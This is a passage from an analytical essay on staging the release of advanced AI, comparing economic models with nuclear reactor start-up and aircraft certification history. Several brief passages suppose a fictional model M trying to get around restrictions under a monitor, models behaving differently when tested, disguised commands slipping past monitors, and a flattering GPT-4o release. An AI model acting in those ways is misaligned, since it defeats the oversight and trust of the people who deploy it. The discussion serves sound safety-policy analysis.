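The best policy is to release the system to everyone at once if each user's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm their use does to everyone else. Otherwise, a regulator should require a limited trial before deciding whether to approve a full release. The trial should be larger when its results are more valuable for that decision, and smaller when each extra user is expected to cause more harm.

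Making developers pay for any damage might seem simpler, and it works in the model if developers and the regulator agree about the risk and developers can afford to pay. It can fail when they disagree. Suppose a release would bring $50 million in benefits, which the developer could collect from its customers. The regulator expects $100 million in damage, but the developer expects only $20 million. The developer will release the system even if it has to pay for all the damage, because it expects to make $30 million, while the regulator expects society to lose $50 million.

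A tax based on the expected damage could correct this, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. A direct limit on the number of users avoids this problem and still works when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

The first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version instead favours a trial followed by approval. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Its model concerns a choice between two competing technologies, so it does not directly contradict the 2026 result.

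The case for compulsory trials rests on three assumptions that may not hold for frontier models:

- **The release is reversible.** If it is not, a trial cannot inform a later decision, and the regulator can only allow the system or forbid it.
- **The first users provide the most information.** For a rare failure, the chance of seeing it rises roughly in proportion to use, so the first hundred users reveal no more than the next hundred. A small trial may then cost more than it is worth.
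- **The regulator's beliefs are the right ones for judging welfare.** If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will block systems that would do more good than harm.

The model's periods also have no specified length. The model helps a company decide how many people should use a system before the next gate, but the company would need something like Bostrom's calculation to decide how many months to wait.

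### Future generations

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and this makes a large difference. Extinction would also prevent every future life, while a delay of a few years would not. He accepts that future people matter and says he left them for later work, which he admits he may never do. He also notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays could be justified if they lowered the risk of extinction.

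An earlier model, which Binder published in 2021 and Bostrom cites, shows how the wait changes. Its only goal is for humanity to survive. The cost of waiting is therefore the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, instead of each person's chance of dying. If that yearly chance is m, people should launch when

P = m / (r + m)

If m is 0.1%, the starting risk is 20% and r is 0.5, people should wait until the risk falls to 0.2%, which takes 9.2 years instead of 2.9. If m is 1%, the wait is 4.6 years. Someone who cares about future generations can still favour an early launch, but only if the world is very dangerous without superintelligence.

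### Public consent

Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk an AI catastrophe. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations match what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

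Bostrom's model with risk-averse people partly addresses the point about preferences, but it changes most waits only modestly. It uses estimates from health economics of how people compare ordinary lengths of life, which may not apply to a gamble with everyone's life. Bostrom does not answer the point about consent, though he does say that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom expects this defence and rejects it, arguing that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first.

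Consent would be hard to obtain even if everyone accepted the model, because people's interests differ. With a 20% starting risk and an r of 0.5, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait less than five months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 3.7 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the old, sick and poor, favours an earlier launch. This is a reason to consider their interests, but it does not give a company the right to take the risk for everyone else.

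### Uncertainty about safety progress

Nobody knows how quickly waiting would reduce the risk. Bostrom deals with this by trying a wide range of rates, but someone still has to act on one of them. Suppose the risk is 20% and a company must choose between launching now and waiting 2.6 years, which is the best wait if research halves the risk each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, the chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch is:

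| | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research cuts the risk by 50% a year | 80% | 91% |
| Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | 80% | 75% |

Launching too early lowers the chance of success by 11 percentage points, while waiting when it doesn't help lowers it by 5. If the two rates are equally likely, waiting is better, with an average chance of 83%. A company could do even better by waiting a few months, measuring its progress, and continuing to wait only if the risk is falling. Progress is hard to measure, though, because a company may fix many known faults without learning how many unknown ones remain.

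The rate also depends on what people do during the hold. If a company stops its model and moves its researchers to other projects, the risk to its users will be the same when the model restarts.

### Rivals and the length of a hold

Competition may end a pause long before the best time to launch. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

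A three-month hold could still be useful if progress is fastest at the beginning. It would reduce a 20% risk to about 15% at Bostrom's initial rate of 70% a year, but only to 19.5% at the slower rate of 10% a year. Most holds in 2026 were shorter than three months.

The hold would make a rival's system safer only if the company shared what it learned and the rival used it. Bostrom suggests that very clear evidence of danger might persuade the rival to stop too. He also thinks the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

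## Nuclear power: from test reactors to large plants

Since the 1950s, nuclear engineers have been deciding when to move from small tests to public use. They start up each reactor in measured steps, with routine pauses. The American industry as a whole grew less carefully. In the 1960s, electricity companies ordered very large reactors before anyone had run a comparable one for long.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Engineers call a reactor critical when this chain reaction just sustains itself, so a working reactor is normally critical. Operators stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons.

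### Two accidents at test reactors

The Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) in Idaho was built to show that a reactor could make more fuel than it used. According to the trade magazine POWER, it produced only 0.2 megawatts (MW) of electricity, about as much as a small backup generator. It had a dangerous flaw. Under some conditions, a rise in power sped up the reaction, which raised the power further.

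On 29 November 1955, the staff ran an experiment to study this flaw. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, the scientist in charge cut off the coolant and disconnected the automatic shutdown, which would have ended the test too early. He had warned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency then responsible for nuclear power, that the core could melt if the shutdown was mistimed. When the power rose faster than expected, the operator pressed the button for a slow shutdown instead of the fast one (Touran, 2022). Between 40% and 50% of the core melted, and the staff evacuated the building. The reactor received a new core in 1957.

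The other accident killed three people. SL-1 was a prototype of a small power plant for remote military bases, with an electrical output of 0.2 MW. On 3 January 1961, its crew was reconnecting a control rod to the machinery that moved it. One of them pulled the rod out much too far by hand, and the reactor exploded. East Idaho News notes that the rod had a history of sticking, but investigators never established why he pulled it so far. One lesson, according to What Is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster*, was that withdrawing a single rod should never be enough to start a reactor.

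Both reactors were small and stood in a desert, which protected the public but not the workers beside them. The accidents show different limits of the prototype stage. At EBR-I, the staff were testing for a known danger when they made a mistake with the controls. SL-1 had been running since 1958, but after two years of operation nobody had corrected a design in which one rod could cause an explosion.

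### From demonstration plants to very large orders

In January 1955, the AEC launched the Power Reactor Demonstration Program. Electricity companies would build and run reactors of several designs, while the AEC paid for some of the research and waived fuel charges. Separately, the AEC and a Pittsburgh electricity company built Shippingport, a 60 MW plant that began operating in December 1957.

The demonstration programme showed which reactor designs worked, as a prototype stage should. Yankee Rowe, a water-cooled plant in Massachusetts, ran for three decades. Some of the more unusual designs failed within a few years. At Fermi 1, near Detroit, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in 1966 and some of the fuel melted. These failures were expensive for the companies involved, but the country did not yet depend on the designs.

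Companies began ordering commercial plants before the results were available. In December 1963, a New Jersey company ordered the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric at a fixed price. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices, hoping to profit from later orders, and lost heavily on them. Buyers took the low prices as evidence that nuclear power was cheap, although the prices were below what the plants cost to build.

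| Reactor | Entered service | Approximate electrical output |
|---|---|---|
| EBR-I | 1951 | 0.2 MW |
| Shippingport | 1957 | 60 MW |
| Dresden 1 | 1960 | 200 MW |
| Oyster Creek | 1969 | 515 MW when ordered, later more |
| Browns Ferry 1 | 1974 | 1,065 MW |
| Three Mile Island 2 | 1978 | 900 MW |

Reactor size grew less steadily than the dates suggest. The Tennessee Valley Authority ordered Browns Ferry in 1966, when the largest commercial reactor running in the United States produced less than 300 MW. Companies had ordered dozens of large units by the time Oyster Creek, about half the size of Browns Ferry, could provide operating experience. The AEC did not limit the size of new reactors until 1973, when it set a ceiling of 3,800 MW of heat, or about 1,300 MW of electricity.

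### What the larger size contributed to later problems

Size changed the safety problem because a reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Radioactive material in the fuel initially gives off about 6% of the reactor's full heat output, which was about 14 MW at Shippingport and about 200 MW at Browns Ferry. The AEC had relied on the containment, the strong building around a reactor, to hold whatever a melted core released. In the mid-1960s its advisers realised that the core of a very large reactor might melt through the containment. The AEC then had to depend much more on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested on a large reactor.

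Costs also rose. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) found that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their initial estimates. Cantor and Hewlett (1988) found that larger plants took so much longer to build that the delays cancelled the expected savings per unit of output. Costs also increased because regulators added requirements during construction, often in response to problems at other plants, and because high interest rates made every delay more expensive.

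This rapid growth only partly explains the accident at Three Mile Island, though it is often given as the cause. On 28 March 1979, three months after unit 2 of the Pennsylvania plant entered commercial service, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although the containment held and little radiation escaped. A smaller reactor could also have had a faulty valve and confusing instruments, but it would have had less heat to remove while the operators worked out what was wrong.

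The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. Davis-Besse was still in its start-up period and running at 9% power. The staff found the problem after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer of both reactors urged his company to send operators new instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident. The gradual start-up had exposed a dangerous mistake at low power, but the industry failed to pass on what it had learned.

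### How a single plant reaches full power

The traditional way to license a nuclear plant in the United States is to get a construction permit, then a separate operating licence. Since 1989, a company can instead apply for a combined licence, but it must still show before loading fuel that it built the plant as approved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, makes these decisions.

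Operators then load the fuel in small amounts. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* describes how the company Aalo did this in 2026, comparing the readings of neutron detectors with its predictions after each addition. The method depends on a number, k, which is the size of each generation of splits compared with the one before. While k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out on its own. With a steady outside source of neutrons, the number of neutrons in the core is proportional to

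1 / (1 − k)

The source is multiplied 10 times at k = 0.90, 20 times at 0.95, and 100 times at 0.99. Operators can therefore see criticality approaching and estimate how much more fuel they need to reach it. If the readings don't match the prediction, operators stop adding fuel, even though nothing has gone wrong.

After reaching criticality, a large plant first runs at no more than about 5% of full power while operators check that the control rods and safety systems behave as calculated. They then raise the power, typically holding at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for tests. In some tests, they deliberately shut down the turbine or disconnect the plant from the grid. If a measurement falls outside the limits set beforehand, engineers have to explain it before the power goes any higher.

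Low power is useful because it limits the possible harm. A reactor that has run only briefly at 5% power contains much less radioactive material than one that has run at full power for a year, and it gives off much less heat after a shutdown.

Holds can also come before any power is produced. Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022, was preparing to restart when a fuel assembly tipped during loading on 30 August 2026. Its owner put the restart on hold. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) reports that the NRC later approved a plan to retrieve the assembly and said no radiation had escaped. The NRC also found that employees in two departments were afraid to raise safety concerns. That finding matters for any system of gates, because employees may know about problems that instruments can't detect, and may not report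 them if they are afraid.

### Shoreham, the plant that stopped after low power

The Shoreham plant, on Long Island in New York, passed low-power testing but never entered commercial service. The Long Island Lighting Company had enlarged the planned reactor from about 540 to 820 MW before construction began in the early 1970s. The plant ultimately cost more than $5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area around each plant. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate people near Shoreham. It refused to take part in the plan, and New York State supported it. The NRC still allowed the plant to operate at up to 5% power in July 1985. The reactor passed its low-power tests but remained shut down for most of the next four years. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the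 state to close the plant. In its lifetime, Shoreham produced about as much energy as it would have in two days at full power.

The low-power tests went well, but they showed only how the reactor behaved, and the unresolved dispute was about roads, beaches and local government. The company could have found out whether the county would cooperate much earlier, before it spent most of the money.

The low-power tests also made Shoreham harder to abandon, because they left the reactor radioactive and dismantling it then required special work. New York had opposed the low-power licence partly for this reason. A limited stage can therefore have irreversible effects, and before starting one, a developer should check whether the conditions for later stages can be met.

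### Special rules for prototype reactors

American regulations give a company two main ways to show that a new type of reactor is safe. It can use analysis, separate tests and experience to show that each safety feature works and that the features work together. Or it can test a prototype plant over a wide enough range of conditions, including some accidents.

The NRC defines a prototype as a plant that is similar to the intended commercial plant in features and size but may have extra safety features. The NRC can also restrict where the prototype is built and how it operates during testing. A small early reactor such as EBR-I would not count as a prototype for a large plant under this definition.

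The rule supports AI developers' move from releasing smaller models first to giving a few users the full model, since with a full-size prototype they don't have to guess what will change with size. A full-size prototype is also more expensive. For a 1,000 MW reactor, it costs about as much as the product. Electricity companies have usually had to sell its power to pay for it, so the first customer has often received the prototype.

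### The dispute over whether experience made plants cheaper

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that France's latest reactors cost more than three times as much per unit of capacity as its earliest, after inflation, which he called "negative learning". Later plants should cost less if companies learn by building, and France seemed to have ideal conditions for this. One state-owned company built 58 reactors to a few standard designs, under stable regulation.

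Grubler had to estimate the cost of each reactor from the company's yearly spending. Using better figures that France's national auditor published in 2012, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) found a much smaller increase. They also found that costs tended to fall when the company repeated the same model and to rise when it moved to a larger one. This suggests that French engineers did learn, but lost some of the benefit each time the design changed.

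*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) presents cost data for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose sharply in the United States but much less in some other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half. The paper concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that independent auditors had not checked the Korean figures. They also criticised the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction as if the plant had been built in one night. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8% a year, interest adds about $1.1 billion by the end. If the same spending is spread over ten years, interest adds about $2.5 billion. Overnight costs are still useful for judging whether the work itself became more efficient, but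 not whether the plants became cheaper for the people who paid for them.

The evidence suggests that experience helps most when a company repeats the same design, and that larger or more complicated designs can easily cancel the gain. Reactors also offer fewer chances to learn than airliners, with which the sociologist John Downer has compared them, because there are far fewer reactors and they vary more.

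### The 2025–2026 reactor pilot programme

The United States has recently returned to small test reactors. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies that August, and the companies paid for everything themselves, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

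A project has to pass five gates:

- a partnership agreement
- an agreement on how the company will design for nuclear safety
- a preliminary safety analysis
- a final safety analysis
- a readiness review before the company loads fuel

Four reactors met the deadline, and a fifth followed a month later.

| Reactor and company | Site | First critical in 2026 | Later progress or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
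| Mark-0, Antares | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Dismantled for a successor that should run at full electrical power for six months in 2027 |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June | Producing tens of kilowatts of heat by late June |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Further physics tests at almost no power |
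| Groves-1, Oklo | Texas | 5 August | Cleared for unrestricted operation in November |

Three of the four reactors that met the deadline belonged to the original pilot, while Unity came from a related programme. The order had also envisaged reactors outside the national laboratories, and by July only Ward 250 clearly fit that description.

The reactors did reach criticality quickly, but this is an early milestone. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself while producing almost no heat. It tested the physics of the core, but not whether the plant could remove heat for months, run a turbine or cope with a fault at full power. Ward 250 went further because Valar had installed its cooling and control systems before start-up, but POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*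 gives its initial test power as only 100 kilowatts of heat.

Groves-1 shows that a hold can continue after criticality. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported on 12 November that the department had cleared the reactor's last hold point, about three months after its first chain reaction. The clearance does not permit a commercial plant, because the department authorises tests, while the NRC licenses commercial reactors. A rule the NRC finished in October lets companies use test data from these programmes in their applications, but the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial design.

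Supporters say the programme restores prototyping, a step the industry had been skipping. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that when the first real test of a design is also the first commercial project, every unsolved problem appears "at the most expensive possible moment". Its example is two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where builders repeatedly had to stop to solve problems that a prototype might have revealed. Small reactors make prototypes affordable, which is a strong argument for trying small reactors.

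Critics object to how the government sped up the projects. The Department of Energy rewrote its safety rules after consulting the companies but not the public, and exempted the reactors from environmental reviews, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations". The department said the rules it cut were unnecessary. The five successful reactor start-ups do not settle whether it was right. Safety rules mostly guard against rare events, and few of these would probably have occurred while reactors ran at almost no power for a few months.

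Passing a gate is supposed to depend on evidence, but a deadline fixed to a national anniversary also gives people a reason to accept weaker evidence as the date approaches. At least one company, Radiant, did let the date pass. It expected in June to miss the deadline, and in November its reactor was still in its readiness review.

Some companies are nevertheless preparing for later stages before they have results from the current one. Aalo had finished digging the foundations for its full-power reactor before its test reactor went critical. Radiant had broken ground on a factory intended to make about 50 reactors a year. These reactors are much smaller than those of the 1960s, and a company can change a factory before production starts. But at that production rate, a flaw that takes two years of operation to appear could by then exist in a hundred identical reactors.

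### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear regulators can ask for strong evidence before a reactor starts because they know the main ways it can do harm. Their usual method, probabilistic risk analysis, lists the possible accidents and adds up how often each should happen multiplied by how much damage it would do:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here R is the total expected damage per year, f is the yearly frequency of an accident and c is its cost. An accident expected once in 10,000 years that would cost $10 billion adds $1 million a year to R. R leaves out any accident that nobody has thought of, however bad it might be. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that the method is therefore impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all their possible failures, especially when attackers adapt. They suggest methods that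 need less knowledge, such as several layers of defence, a series of prototypes and controlled release.

Nuclear engineers have also missed important failures, so the contrast with AI is slightly overstated. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled many of the safety systems. Still, the engineers knew they had to prevent the loss of cooling and the escape of radioactive material, whereas an AI developer may not know which of a model's abilities will cause the worst harm.

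In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) draws a stricter lesson from industries such as nuclear power. Miotti, who leads the advocacy group Control AI, wants developers to provide positive evidence of safety before they run dangerous experiments, and criticises company frameworks for assuming that a model is safe until a test shows otherwise. OpenAI partly answered this criticism with Astra by tightening controls when it could not rule out the Critical level. But ruling out an ability is easier than proving that a capable model will behave well. If nobody knows how to prove good behaviour, Miotti's rule would amount to a ban until someone does. Miotti would probably accept such a ban for the most dangerous systems, but a government that adopted the rule should be clear that it is choosing one.

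The procedure for starting up one reactor transfers fairly well to AI. Most usefully, engineers write down what they expect before each increase in power, then stop if they see something else. Suppose the company that built M expects about ten attempts to get around restrictions in the next 10,000 sessions, and its monitors record forty. Even if every attempt failed, the company has learned that it understands M less well than it thought, and it should hold M at the current stage.

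AI developers, however, have no equivalent of k. A reactor's neutron count rises in a known way as it approaches criticality, but a model may give no comparable sign that it is close to a dangerous ability. It can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Reactor power also forms a natural scale, whereas halving a model's users does not necessarily halve the danger.

Good gates at each plant did not limit how far the next design went beyond experience, which was a separate problem as the industry grew in the 1960s. AI companies face a similar problem when they train a new model before they have learned much from the previous one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, which is less time than Groves-1 took to go from its first chain reaction to unrestricted operation. OpenAI's proposed industry-wide limits would address this problem more directly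 than a gate for a single model.

Slow construction gave the nuclear industry years to reconsider its orders, though cancelling a half-built plant was expensive. A company can put a model on thousands of computers in hours, so a flaw can spread before anyone has studied it. Repairs can spread just as quickly if the company has kept the weights. After Three Mile Island, owners spent years refitting their plants one at a time, while OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone.

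## Aviation: test flights, certificates and gradual extension of permission

Aircraft engineers get far more practice than reactor builders, because hundreds or thousands of nearly identical copies of a successful airliner fly for decades. Regulators give permission in steps. The manufacturer flies a few test aircraft without passengers, then gets approval for the design and for the factory. Airlines can later earn permission to use the aircraft on more demanding routes.

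### From the first flight to airline service

In the United States, a new design usually starts with an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It lets the manufacturer's crews fly a test aircraft but not carry paying passengers. Engineers calculate the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads at which it should be safe, and test pilots then explore it in small steps.

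Flutter is one danger that test crews approach gradually. It occurs when the airflow feeds a vibration in the wing or tail until the structure breaks. At each speed, the crew shakes the structure slightly and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the vibration lasts longer at each step, the aircraft is getting closer to flutter, and the engineers can estimate how much faster it can safely go. The measurements serve the same purpose as the neutron count in a reactor start-up. Flutter can begin with little warning, so the crew increases speed in smaller steps near the limit.

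The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to stop test flights if its test pilot is "unable or unwilling" to make one of them, or if it finds faults that would make further data meaningless or further testing too dangerous. The manufacturer can resume only after showing that it has corrected the problem. A pilot can therefore halt the programme without first proving that a flight is unsafe, a power that the testers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o did not have.

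The required flights include at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours otherwise. UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums. These flights have to give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable. A training quiz from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, marks "technical certainty" as the wrong answer. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure are compatible with one failure every 100 hours, which is ten million times the target rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so the evidence that the design is safe has to come mostly from analysis, ground tests and experience with earlier aircraft.

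| Step | Main evidence | What it permits | What can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Inspection of the test aircraft and a plan for its flights | Test flights | A dangerous fault or a test pilot's refusal |
| Type certificate | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests of the design | Use of the design as the basis for production | A change to the design, or an unsafe condition found in service |
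| Production approval | Inspection of the factory and its quality checks | Building copies under the manufacturer's own quality system | A new factory, or copies that do not match the design |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Proof that one particular aircraft matches the design | Flights by that aircraft | Missed maintenance or an unapproved modification |
| Airline approval | Trained crews and a maintenance programme | Passenger flights on agreed kinds of route | Reported failures, or a more demanding route |

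Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures, and the regulator can order repairs to every aircraft of the same type. If the manufacturer changes the design, it normally has to test only the parts that the change affects. This saves a lot of repeated work, but someone has to judge correctly how far the effects extend. A sufficiently large change requires a new type certificate.

### The Cook–Craigie plan

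In the late 1940s, two US Air Force generals, Orval Cook and Laurence Craigie, proposed dropping the separate prototype stage to bring new aircraft into service faster. A manufacturer would make its production tools early, use them to build a small number of aircraft, fix the faults found in flight tests, and then speed up production. The generals thought this made sense only if the Air Force was very confident that the aircraft would go into full production.

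In November 1951, the Air Force chose the plan for an interceptor that became the F-102. Its manufacturer, Convair, had already flown an experimental aircraft with a similar triangular wing, so confidence in the plan seemed reasonable. But the new aircraft had to fly faster than sound. Wallace's *The Whitcomb Area Rule* describes how even the best designs of the period could not overcome a sharp rise in drag near that speed.

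Wind-tunnel tests in early 1953 showed that Convair had underestimated the drag, but the company did not accept this until mid-year. The first F-102 flew that October and crashed nine days later. Flights by another aircraft confirmed that the design could not exceed 98% of the speed of sound. By then, Convair had bought 30,000 production tools and had to discard 20,000 of them.

Engineers lengthened the fuselage and narrowed its middle, and in December 1954 the new version flew faster than sound. The F-102 entered service in April 1956, almost three years after the originally planned production date. The plan wasted time and money but did not ruin the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Richard Whitcomb’s Triple Play* puts the delay from the redesign at two years and notes that about 1,000 of the aircraft went on to serve.

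Starting with a small number did help, because when the F-102 turned out to need a larger tail fin in 1956, Convair had to refit only 25 finished aircraft. The Air Force had also made production conditional on test flights again in late 1954, when it withheld the money for 108 aircraft until the new shape had flown well.

Manufacturers now often build their test aircraft on the production line, because computer models predict an airliner's performance much better than engineers could in 1951. This works when a design stays close to what engineers can predict. An AI company takes the same risk as Convair if it builds products around a new AI model and signs up customers before it knows how the model behaves.

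### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

The rule for twin-engine airliners is the clearest example of permission growing with evidence. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. American rules therefore kept these airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they can fly on one engine. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for longer limits. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the history and the conditions.

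| Maximum time from an airport | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No figure given | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 or less | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, as an exception in the North Pacific | 0.02 or less | Approval for 180 minutes |
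| 240 minutes | 2007, in certain regions | 0.01 or less | Approval for 180 minutes |
| More than 240 minutes | 2007, on certain routes | 0.01 or less | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including at least 12 at 240 |

The limits are easier to understand with a short calculation. If an engine shuts down λ times per hour on average, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a diversion of t hours is about

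λ × t

At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of a shutdown during a two-hour diversion is 10 in 100,000. At 0.02, the chance during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. The FAA allowed a longer diversion but lowered the limit on shutdowns enough that the calculated risk during the diversion fell.

An engine also has to stop first, and the chance of this on a ten-hour flight with two engines is about 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 4 in 10,000. Multiplying the two chances gives one double failure in about 42 million flights, even if every diversion takes the full three hours. Nobody could have measured such a rare event in trials. The FAA could count single shutdowns instead, because they are much more common and usually end in a safe landing.

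Before approving an aircraft and engine together, the FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. At the 0.02 limit, that allows five shutdowns. Five shutdowns are fairly weak evidence, since chance could produce so few even if the true rate were about twice the limit. So the FAA also examined the cause of each shutdown and required a list of corrections. After approval, it continued to monitor the rate across the world fleet.

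The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. The FAA cites two flights in which twin-engine airliners lost all power, both because they ran out of fuel. In 1983, ground staff had loaded too little, and in 2001, the crew did not know about a leak. Both aircraft landed safely. Better engines would not have prevented either power loss, so the 2007 rule required newly designed aircraft to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert. Rules also limit maintenance on both engines at once, because a mechanic can make the same mistake on both.

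When an airline exceeds the limit on engine shutdowns, the FAA first asks for the cause and the remedy rather than automatically withdrawing its approval. A single shutdown can put a small fleet over the strictest limit. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of a hundred such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. If several shutdowns point to a common fault in the airline's programme, the FAA can shorten the permitted time or revoke the approval.

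Long twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA attributes much of this decline to its design and maintenance requirements. The requirement to investigate each shutdown gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to fix the causes, though engines might have improved anyway. For diversions longer than 180 minutes, the FAA considers engines reliable enough that other equipment sets the limit. For example, the system that suppresses a fire in the cargo hold must last for the whole diversion.

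An AI company could similarly extend the time a model works without supervision. It might let M, the fictional model used earlier, work alone for one hour at a time and count how often the monitor stops it from getting around a restriction. If the rate fell below a limit set beforehand, and engineers understood the remaining cases, M could work for two hours. The company would still have to look for problems that defeat both M and its monitor, as an empty fuel tank stops both engines. One example is a disguised command that neither identifies as dangerous.

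### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, passed every check that regulators required. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners of its time, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference between inside and outside pressure.

According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the state airline BOAC ordered the Comet in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew. The aircraft first had special certificates for test flights, then received a full certificate in early 1952. Passenger service began that May.

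The rules required a test at 1.33 times the normal cabin pressure, but De Havilland tested to twice the normal pressure. The company believed a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. The Air Registration Board, which advised the government on certificates, agreed.

In 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, de Havilland tested a cabin for fatigue by pressurising it repeatedly. The metal cracked at the corner of a window after 16,000 cycles. The company expected the aircraft to make only 10,000 flights, so the result was reassuring. But it had used the same cabin for earlier high-pressure tests. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that those tests had permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets in service, which had not been through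 them.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights, real or simulated, before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test cabin | 16,000 |
| Aircraft later tested in a water tank | About 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |

An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it trains a model on a set of tests and then uses those tests to judge whether the model is safe.

The Elba aircraft broke up on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and de Havilland modified every part that it thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed on 23 March, once these modifications were complete, although the cause was still unknown. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate. The modifications had not fixed the real fault, fatigue in the cabin, because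 de Havilland had not suspected it.

Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it failed at the corner of a hatch window. The inquiry found that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no definite answer about the Naples aircraft because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955), but the court thought the same explanation fitted.

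By April 1954, BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, but that total was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed because no single aircraft was old. The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. Metal fatigue makes failure more likely with each flight, so a month of safe flying by a thousand new aircraft would not show whether they would be safe in their second year.

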